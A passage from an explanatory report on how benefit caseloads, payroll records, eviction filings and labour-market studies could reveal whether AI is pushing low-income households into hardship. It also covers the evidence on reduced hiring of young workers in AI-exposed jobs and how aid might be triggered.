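| Florida | +0.9 points | −12.8% |
| Massachusetts | +0.7 points | +13.5% |
| Arkansas | +0.6 points | −26.4% |
| Arizona | +0.5 points | −22.7% |

Unemployment rose equally in Oregon and Florida, but the number of people receiving unemployment benefits rose in one state and fell in the other. NELP blames state rules and procedures, which seem to explain much of the gap, although state unemployment rates are noisy and some of the newly unemployed may have quit or just started looking for work. A family's hardship is much less likely to appear in these records in Florida than in Oregon.

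Rule changes can also inflate the number of recipients. In 2020 Congress temporarily let self-employed and gig workers claim unemployment benefits, and the share of unemployed people receiving them reached as much as 88%, according to Equitable Growth. Part of that year's surge in recipients therefore came from wider coverage.

### What claims show if hiring slows

Suppose 20 of a company's 100 clerks leave each year to retire or take other jobs. The company normally replaces them, but with AI it no longer needs to, so after a year it has 80 clerks and has laid off nobody. The people who left don't need benefits, and the people it would have hired may be school-leavers or parents returning to work, who can't claim. The company could therefore cut a fifth of these jobs without causing any new benefit claims.

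Slower hiring can still show up in how long people stay on benefits. The number of recipients is roughly the number who start each week multiplied by the average number of weeks they stay. If 200,000 people start each week and stay for 9 weeks, 1.8 million are receiving benefits at any time. If they take a week longer to find work, the total rises to 2 million with no change in new claims.

The total number of recipients is a better signal of weak hiring than new claims are, but it weakens as people run out of benefits. The share of recipients who use up their benefits helps show whether the total is falling because people found work or because their benefits ended.

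### Food benefits after the 2025 law

SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, should be a better indicator for low-income households. A family qualifies mainly on its current income, so a cut in pay or hours can make it eligible without anyone losing a job. According to CBPP, participation grew rapidly in each of the four recessions in the past 30 years.

A fall in the number of recipients is less informative than a rise, even when the rules are stable. The number was still falling by 2% to 5% a year from 2014 to 2017, long after the recession that had raised it.

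Since July 2025, the SNAP caseload has reflected changes in eligibility rules. A law passed that month extended work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and ended eligibility for many immigrants who are in the country legally. By August 2026, participation had fallen by 5.7 million people, or nearly 14%, according to CBPP's *SNAP Tracker*. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the law to reduce participation by about 2.4 million people in a typical month.

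The decline could hide a large rise in need. The total would be the same if AI had cut the pay of a million people who then joined the programme, and the new rules and paperwork had removed 6.7 million people instead of 5.7 million.

Caseload figures don't distinguish people who left food stamps for a better job from people who lost their benefits over paperwork. *Food stamp enrollment plunges* (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026) describes several reasons for the drop in enrollment. Arizona's caseload fell by more than half in a year, and the state largely blamed its own trouble in applying the new rules. A food-bank director in Florida said that immigrants who still qualified were afraid to claim. Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation said some of the drop was probably a natural decline from the pandemic peak, and that it would be a step forward if people were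 leaving because they had found work. LaDiamond Lopez, a mother of two in Phoenix, lost her benefits in January because officials wanted more documents, and has been skipping meals so that her children can eat.

In To Vima's *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns* (2026), a spokesperson for the USDA, which had cancelled its own food survey, notes that participation numbers do not directly measure food insecurity.

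The federal count is also slower than unemployment claims. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026), a table dated 14 August, runs only through May, though some states publish within a month. Revisions can be large. FRAC's *SNAP Participation Dashboard* shows that in September 2026 the USDA lowered Georgia's July 2025 count by 413,423 people and raised its May 2026 count by 133,593. Together the two changes shrank Georgia's apparent decline between those months by about 547,000 people.

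### Medicaid

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, has the same problem. States could not remove people from it during the pandemic. When that protection ended in 2023, they dropped over 25 million people, 69% of them for paperwork or procedural reasons (KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*). Enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme fell by nearly 5.1 million, or 6.4%, between January 2025 and April 2026 (ACA Signups' *CMS posts enrollment report*).

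Medicaid work requirements will further distort enrolment figures. They begin in January 2027 for many adults in most states, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026). Enrolment could drop sharply that year even if more families lose income.

### Separating need from rules

An agency could make its records much more useful by publishing how many people join and leave a programme, as well as the total enrolled. The figures here are invented and describe a state with a million food-benefit recipients.

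| People per month | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joined for the first time | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Returned after a gap | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Left because income rose | −15,000 | −12,000 |
| Left because of rules or paperwork | −35,000 | −74,000 |
| Change in caseload | 0 | −30,000 |

The caseload is falling by 3% a month, but the number of first-time joiners is up by 30% and exits due to higher earnings are down. The last two changes point to growing need.

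It is useful to count first-time claimants separately because many other applicants have only recently left the program. Agencies make recipients prove their eligibility again at regular intervals, and people who miss the deadline often have to reapply. Digital Government Hub's *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) reports that younger adults, people with jobs and households with children are the most likely to drop out and return in this way. If a state requires more frequent renewals, applications will rise even if nobody has become poorer.

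Applications, including unsuccessful ones, are a better guide to need than approvals. In Los Angeles County, a third of all food-benefit applications fail because the applicant missed an interview, more than fail for all other reasons combined (*SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*). Many of those applicants did need the money. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* linked food-benefit records to credit reports and found that denials for procedural reasons increased debts and late payments and lowered credit scores.

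Agencies also record why they close a case. Michigan closed 695,842 food-benefit accounts in 2025, according to records obtained by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news outlet run by the free-market Mackinac Center (*State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year*, 2026). About 51,000 of the closures, or 7%, were for income above 130% of the poverty line. About 138,000, or 20%, were for an unreturned form or missing information. The recorded reason can mislead, since someone who finds a well-paid job may ignore the next form, so the trend in each category is more useful than its size.

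The 2025 law affected even the groups exempt from its changes to SNAP's work requirement, which limits their use as a baseline. The law did not extend the requirement to people aged 65 and over or to parents of children under 14, so a rise in the number of them receiving SNAP might otherwise indicate growing need. In the 29 states with data, the number of children receiving food benefits fell by 14%, the same percentage as the total number of recipients. Parrott (2026), in *Republicans’ Fast-Track Budget Process Ignores Families Losing Help Affording Groceries*, says that many people who lost benefits were not in the groups the law targeted. Overloaded offices and demands for documents affect everyone who has to renew.

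Comparing places works better where the expanded work requirement starts at different times. It does not begin in some areas until 2027, so applications there in 2026 should be less distorted than elsewhere. The comparison would still fail if those areas differ in other ways, such as having fewer jobs.

### Britain's payroll and Universal Credit records

British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority, HMRC, each payday. The Office for National Statistics uses these reports to publish the number of employees and their median monthly pay about two weeks after the month ends. It also publishes pay at lower and higher percentiles, with breakdowns by age, region and industry. Because the figures show monthly pay rather than an hourly rate, they reflect cuts in hours.

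The first estimates are provisional because some employers' reports arrive late. ONS first estimated that the number of employees fell by 109,000 between April and May 2025, then revised the fall to 25,000 a month later. Payroll data also leave out self-employed people, don't identify occupations, and cover individuals rather than households. The composition effect can distort the pay figures, as it does in US wage statistics, so they need to be read alongside the employee count.

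Universal Credit records supply part of the missing information about households. The benefit is a monthly payment to low-income working-age households, whether or not anyone in them has a job. The government adjusts it using the earnings in payroll reports. Some households can earn a set amount before their payment falls. Beyond that, each extra pound of take-home pay reduces the benefit by 55p. If a cleaner's pay falls from £1,200 a month to £800, her household's payment can rise by up to £220.

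This design covers several groups that US unemployment insurance misses. An 18-year-old school-leaver who has never worked can claim, as can a self-employed driver or an employee whose hours have fallen. Payments don't stop after six months, so people who remain out of work usually stay in the data. But a couple with more than £16,000 in savings can't claim, so many clerks' families would not appear until they had spent some of their savings.

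The published Universal Credit caseload is a poor measure of need. It grew for years as the government moved people over from older benefits, and changes to the work-search rules have shifted people between categories. A much better statistic would be the number of households already on Universal Credit whose earnings have fallen by, say, a fifth over three months. It would not depend on new claims, and the government already holds the data to calculate it every month.

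### Linking records

Most records describe one part of a household's finances. A payroll file shows that a clerk's wage stopped, but not that her husband took on more shifts or that the family is behind on rent. Linking the files for the same people combines this information.

The Nordic countries routinely link administrative records on household income. Each resident has a personal number that appears in tax, benefit and population records, and the population register shows who lives together. Finnish employers must report each wage payment to a national register within five days, and benefit agencies also report what they pay. A statistics office can therefore add up a household's wages and benefits without relying on its members to remember them.

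Analysts can also use linked records to find people who need help but don't claim it, who are missing from benefit caseloads. For example, they could count households whose earnings have halved and who have received no benefit since. They could also follow receptionists for two years after their jobs ended, or compare families who lost benefits with families who kept them. But linking records does not guarantee fast statistics. Nordic statistics offices still publish most household income figures once a year, partly because final tax data on self-employment and investments arrive late.

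In the United States, the closest equivalent to the payroll reports is the wage record that employers file each quarter with their state's unemployment insurance agency. The Realtime Inequality estimates use BLS's county and industry totals from these filings, which come out about five months after the quarter ends. If wages began to fall on 1 July, the first full quarter of data would appear around the following March. State analysts could see the data months earlier, since employers file within about a month of the quarter's end.

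The filings list each person's earnings but not who lives together, and only some states collect hours. Cramer and Nunn point out that the filings also don't show why a job ended, or whether someone is looking for work or has retired. In 2024 only 2.4% of people without jobs were unemployed following a layoff, so a gap in a person's wage record is usually not a sign of job loss.

Those gaps are hard to fill for legal and organisational reasons. Each state holds its own wage and benefit records, often in separate agencies, and researchers usually have to negotiate for them state by state. Federal law tightly restricts the use of tax returns. The federal government has a national directory of new hires and quarterly wages, but Congress created it to enforce child support and allows few other uses.

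Mistrust can also make these records less complete. The federal government wants to use data on food-benefit recipients to find fraud, and it is suing Michigan for refusing to share it. If families expect their records to reach immigration or fraud investigators, some will stop claiming benefits. Statistical agencies reduce this risk by replacing names with codes and barring the use of the data against individuals, but people have to believe that this rule will be followed.

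### Eviction filings, helplines and food banks

Eviction filings, the court cases that landlords start to remove tenants, are useful because they cover renters, whom mortgage data exclude. A tenant who loses a job on 1 July and misses the rent on 1 August might face a filing by September. The Eviction Lab at Princeton University collects filings from some states and cities and updates them frequently, but there is no complete national count.

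The number of eviction filings depends on local law and landlord practice as well as on unpaid rent. Some landlords file every time the rent is late, as a cheap way to collect it, while others pressure tenants to leave without going to court. In 2020, eviction bans cut filings sharply while many renters were out of work. Longer notice periods and higher court fees also reduce filings, but by less.

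Helpline calls can reveal trouble before a landlord or lender acts. In most of the United States, people can dial 211 to ask for help with food, rent or power bills, and operators record the request and usually the caller's postcode. CBPP reports that calls about food, and the number of people seeking food from pantries, rose significantly over the past year. The SNAP caseload fell over the same period, which suggests that many people who left the programme still needed help. A rise in calls in 2026 would be weak evidence of harm from AI, because the loss of food benefits could account for it.

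Helpline calls rise after an advertising campaign and fall when callers give up waiting. Food-bank figures depend on supply, because a pantry that runs out by noon serves the same number of families however long the queue is. A count of people turned away would be a better measure, but few pantries keep one. Food banks would also need to record first visits separately, since one family coming ten times adds as much to the total as ten families coming once.

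## Telling AI's effects from other causes

A rise in helpline calls or late rent payments shows that families are in trouble, but the cause could be lost work, benefit cuts or higher gas prices. To find out whether AI is the cause, most researchers score each occupation for AI exposure, group occupations by score, and track employment or pay in each group. They usually start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

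Suppose employment in the most exposed jobs falls by 5% while employment in the least exposed jobs grows by 3%. Economists subtract one change from the other, a method they call difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = −5% − 3% = −8 percentage points

This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. A slump that hits every job equally cancels out, but if a slump hits offices harder than building sites, the calculation would wrongly count the difference as an effect of AI.

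The method also assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group, which is a serious problem when studying poor households. Anthropic's list of jobs with no measured exposure includes cooks, dishwashers and bartenders. If AI raises unemployment among office workers by 2 points, they may eat out less, which could raise unemployment among restaurant staff by 1 point. The comparison would then show an effect of 1 point on office workers and none on restaurant staff. The method can also overstate the harm. If data-centre construction creates jobs for builders, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs widens even if no office worker is worse off.

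### Young workers in payroll records

The most closely watched comparison is Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into five groups by an estimate of how many of each occupation's tasks AI language models could do or speed up.

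From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the gap barely affected total employment. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

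The 2025 versions of the paper reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, using a model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% figure has no such adjustment. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. Someone comparing the published headline figures would have overestimated how fast it grew.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations became less common in both exposed and unexposed jobs, so unemployment claims have given little warning.

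Base pay changed similarly in jobs exposed and unexposed to AI, although among people who stayed at the same firm it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. The records exclude overtime, bonuses and tips, so if an employer cut a customer-service worker's overtime, they would not show the loss. Payroll records that included those payments would show whether total pay is falling behind in exposed jobs.

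The Stanford paper's findings on occupations with few graduates bear directly on low-income workers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. Many of the exposed workers in lower-income households have jobs that are hard to do from home, such as receptionist, file clerk or bank teller.

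The ADP sample has few firms with under ten employees and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, the gap was 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed mostly for education, health care and public administration. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference, but the 19% figure probably overstates the gap in the economy as a whole.

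### Unemployment, job mix and missing jobs

A March 2026 study by Anthropic defines exposure more narrowly. A task counts only if a language model could at least halve the time it takes and people already use Anthropic's Claude models for it at work. Fully automated use counts in full, and use that assists a worker counts half. If a clerk spends half her time on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where it assists her, and the rest on work it doesn't touch, her job's exposure is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%. Data entry keyers have an exposure of 67%.

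Anthropic used the monthly jobs survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% who had no measured exposure. The gap had barely changed since late 2022. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an update with newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment in exposed jobs.

That is good evidence against mass displacement but not against smaller losses. Anthropic estimates that it could detect a gap of about one percentage point. A quarter of US workers is about 41 million people, so roughly 400,000 of them could become unemployed before the comparison showed it clearly. The comparison also leaves out unemployed people who have never worked, because they have no previous occupation. To cover them, Anthropic measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. They started exposed jobs at a rate 14% lower than in 2022,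 a difference that was only just statistically significant. Some of those who didn't start one may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. A common way to do this is to add up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total:

change in mix = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

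Change in the occupational mix can be measured as the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 20% of workers to 15% and shop staff rise from 30% to 35%, that share is ½ × (5 + 5) = 5%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Budget Lab's 2026 work still finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

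The Yale measure would detect a collapse of office work, but the Brookings article concedes that it could miss early losses in a few occupations. The measure also does not show whether people who change occupation end up worse off. The clerks in the example might have moved to shop work that pays half as much. If every clerk kept her job but took a 10% pay cut, the measure would not change.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a much larger estimate from November 2026, by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The estimate puts white-collar employment at 31.9 million, about 1.5 million lower than if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so roughly half of the shortfall is growth that did not happen.

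The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall disappears. Retirement and lower immigration could account for some of that slowdown, and the researchers name interest rates and pandemic hiring as possible causes. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is harder to dismiss because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

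*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors. Part of the loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. If they are taking jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had, some of the harm has already reached poorer households, but a study of graduates cannot show that.

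### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Several other changes affected office work at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms stopped hiring after a pandemic boom. Remote work made it harder to train beginners and may have made firms less willing to hire them.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that AI may not be the main cause of the rise in unemployment claims in exposed occupations. For each state and month from 2015 to October 2025, they divide the number of people claiming unemployment benefits in each broad occupation group by the number employed in it. In exposed occupations, this ratio started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterward. The rise closely followed the Federal Reserve's policy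 rate. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, whether a month came before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

A similar pattern appears among graduates in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

The Stanford paper tests the rival explanations by adding controls, which compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

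| Occupations compared after allowing for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but the control may be too weak. It measures how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, and may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work. Better evidence against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

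Pandemic over-hiring explains some of the decline before November 2022. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and had lost that gain by then. They fell another 17 points behind afterward, which a return to normal alone would not explain. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference to the gap, so it does not come only from software companies correcting their hiring.

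Studies disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP records and still found an effect of exposure. The results may differ because the two groups used different data and defined junior workers differently.

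Controlling for education halves the gap. The smaller estimate is better if employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that degrees provide, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. With all three controls, the 95% range runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

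Frank's unemployment records and Stanford's payrolls also cover different people. Most young people looking for a first job cannot claim unemployment benefits, so claims could level off while firms were still cutting back on hiring beginners, and the two sets of results are compatible. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier losses. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers since then, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. The evidence that it has reduced overall employment is weak.

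Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be more direct, but the results so far differ. One study of US firms found that junior employment fell at firms adopting AI relative to others, though Frank and colleagues note that junior employment in that study had already stopped growing in mid-2022. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers in exposed jobs were losing ground to the same extent whether or not their employers encouraged AI use. Firms also choose when to adopt AI, and if struggling firms adopt it to save money, they may cut jobs they would have cut anyway.

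### Asking employers and workers

Another approach is to ask the people involved. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups and publishes results every two weeks. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's report for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, puts the response rate at 10% to 15%.

Until November 2025 the survey asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function, and the share saying yes jumped from 10% to 17%, reaching 18% by February 2026. A café that used a chatbot to write job advertisements would probably have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. A chart that ignored the change would show AI use nearly doubling in a few months, when most of the increase came from the new wording.

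More than 95% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their number of employees. Among the rest, about half reported an increase and half a decrease. But these are counts of firms, and most firms are small. If 25 small firms each add two people and 25 large ones each cut 100, the same number of firms report increases as decreases, but a net 2,450 jobs are lost. Goldschlag also warns that the question gets harder to answer as firms reorganise around AI, because managers can no longer separate its effect from those of their other changes.

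The law requires notice of some layoffs, but these notices cover few of the relevant job losses. US employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, which usually means at least 50 job losses at one site. An employer that stops replacing clerks when they leave doesn't have to file a notice. In 2025, New York became the first state to ask on its notice form whether automation was a reason for the job cuts.

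The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that US companies announce each month and the reasons they give. Frank and colleagues note that companies are blaming AI for a growing share of these cuts, while most studies still find little effect of AI on pay, hours or vacancies. Critics accuse some executives of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they made because of weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Investors may prefer an explanation based on efficiency, but a company worried about a public backlash has a reason to leave AI out. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger, so a rise in AI-attributed cuts may reflect a change in what companies want to say.

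Workers often don't know why they lost a job or didn't get one. A receptionist may hear only that her position was cut, and a school-leaver whose application gets no reply can't tell whether the company filled the post, cancelled it or bought software. BLS's periodic survey of displaced workers has traditionally had respondents choose from broad reasons, such as a closed workplace, too little work or an abolished position, and AI could have contributed to any of them. Workers' accounts are more useful for facts they can observe, such as whether their hours fell after their employer introduced a new system.

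### From jobs to households

None of these sources shows which families became poor. The Stanford records contain a worker's age, occupation and pay, but not who lives with them. A 23-year-old who cannot find office work may live with parents who earn $200,000 or with a mother who needed the extra wage for rent. The 19% gap counts both cases equally. Only about a fifth of highly exposed workers live in lower-income households, so these comparisons mostly reflect workers from better-off households.

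To trace the harm from AI to a household, a statistical agency would need to link four kinds of information about the same people:

- the employer's use of AI, and the date it began
- each worker's occupation, hours and pay, every month or quarter
- the other people in the household, with their incomes and benefits
- signs of hardship, such as missed rent or meals

With these records, an analyst could compare 10,000 clerks whose employers introduced AI in 2025 with similar clerks whose employers did not. She could see how many lost hours or jobs, how much of the lost income their partners' earnings and benefits replaced, and how many families fell below the old 10th percentile of income. She could then do the same for waiters in neighbourhoods where many clerks had lost work, to measure harm that comparisons of exposed and unexposed jobs miss.

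The Census Bureau already holds much of the data needed, including employers' answers about AI, linked state wage records and household surveys. But the wage records arrive late and in most states do not include occupations. Few households appear in both the wage records and a hardship survey, and a worker's employer may not have answered the AI questions. People who were never hired have no employer to link to. To include them, researchers could follow everyone who left school or college in a given year, with or without a degree. *Graduating into Disruption* does this for graduates.

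Proposals for better data mostly concern firms and jobs. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would create an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate federal work on AI and jobs. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. This would produce a regular count, but one that depends on companies' own explanations of why they laid people off.

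Goldschlag argues for upgrading the statistical agencies' existing surveys. The Census Bureau plans to ask about spending on AI in the 2025 round of its annual economic survey, but by mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023. Brookings wants the large AI companies to release data on how customers use their products, as Anthropic does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have frequent records covering every worker, including age and occupation. Even those records would have to be linked to household records to show who had become poor.

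A cheaper first step would be to add a few questions to hardship surveys such as the Census Bureau's HTOPS. The survey could ask people without work what their last job was, and ask everyone whether anyone in the household had lost hours or work in the past year. Analysts could then compare how often clerks' families and other families miss meals. The sample would be too small for a precise answer, but a large difference would show up within months.

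### Should aid depend on the cause?

The difficulty of identifying AI's effects matters most when governments decide whom to help. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that extra support start automatically when measures of displacement pass a set threshold. Help would arrive faster because Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis, and spending would be tied to the problem the public had agreed to pay for.

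If a law paid aid only when AI reduced employment, the choice of statistical controls could decide whether payments started. Suppose the trigger were a 10-point gap in young people's employment between exposed and unexposed jobs. The Stanford estimate without controls, 17.9 points, would start the payments, but the one with all three controls, 8.0 points, would not. The choice between them depends on how one interprets education, which economists have not settled. Outside researchers also could not fully check the calculation, because the payroll records belong to a private company. Anthropic's proposed tiers avoid these problems by tying aid to the ordinary unemployment rate, whatever the cause of the unemployment.

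A programme can also require each applicant to prove what caused their loss, which is harder still. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost jobs because of imports. The original test was so strict that the government approved no workers until 1969. Congress loosened it in 1974, but groups of workers still had to petition the Department of Labor and wait for an investigation. For most of its history, the programme excluded people who worked for service companies, as well as people affected indirectly, such as a waitress whose diner lost its customers when a nearby factory closed. It stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022.

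An AI version would probably exclude the same sort of people. A clerk who could produce a memo announcing the new software might qualify, but a cleaner who lost shifts because the clerk's office had closed, or a school-leaver who never got an interview, would struggle to prove that AI was the cause. Whether a former worker got help would also depend on the employer's account of why the job ended.

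Critics of aid that depends on the cause of hardship would instead give food benefits, unemployment insurance or cash to any household whose income has fallen. Their fairness argument is strong, because a family that cannot pay its rent needs the money whether it lost a job to AI or to a rise in interest rates. Their approach is also faster, since an agency can verify a fall in income from payroll records within weeks. The main objection is cost, because a programme open to everyone also pays out in ordinary recessions, and a legislature that would support workers displaced by AI may not support that.

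Others would prioritize work over payments. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptive policies instead of sweeping ones because the effects of AI will be uneven.

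Choosing the right kind of help requires some knowledge of why people lost work. If high interest rates are holding back office hiring, clerks may need income only until rates fall and their old jobs return. If AI has replaced those jobs, longer payments or training for different work make more sense. Governments could therefore use hardship to decide who gets help now, and use studies of the cause to decide how long the help should last and what else to offer, such as training.
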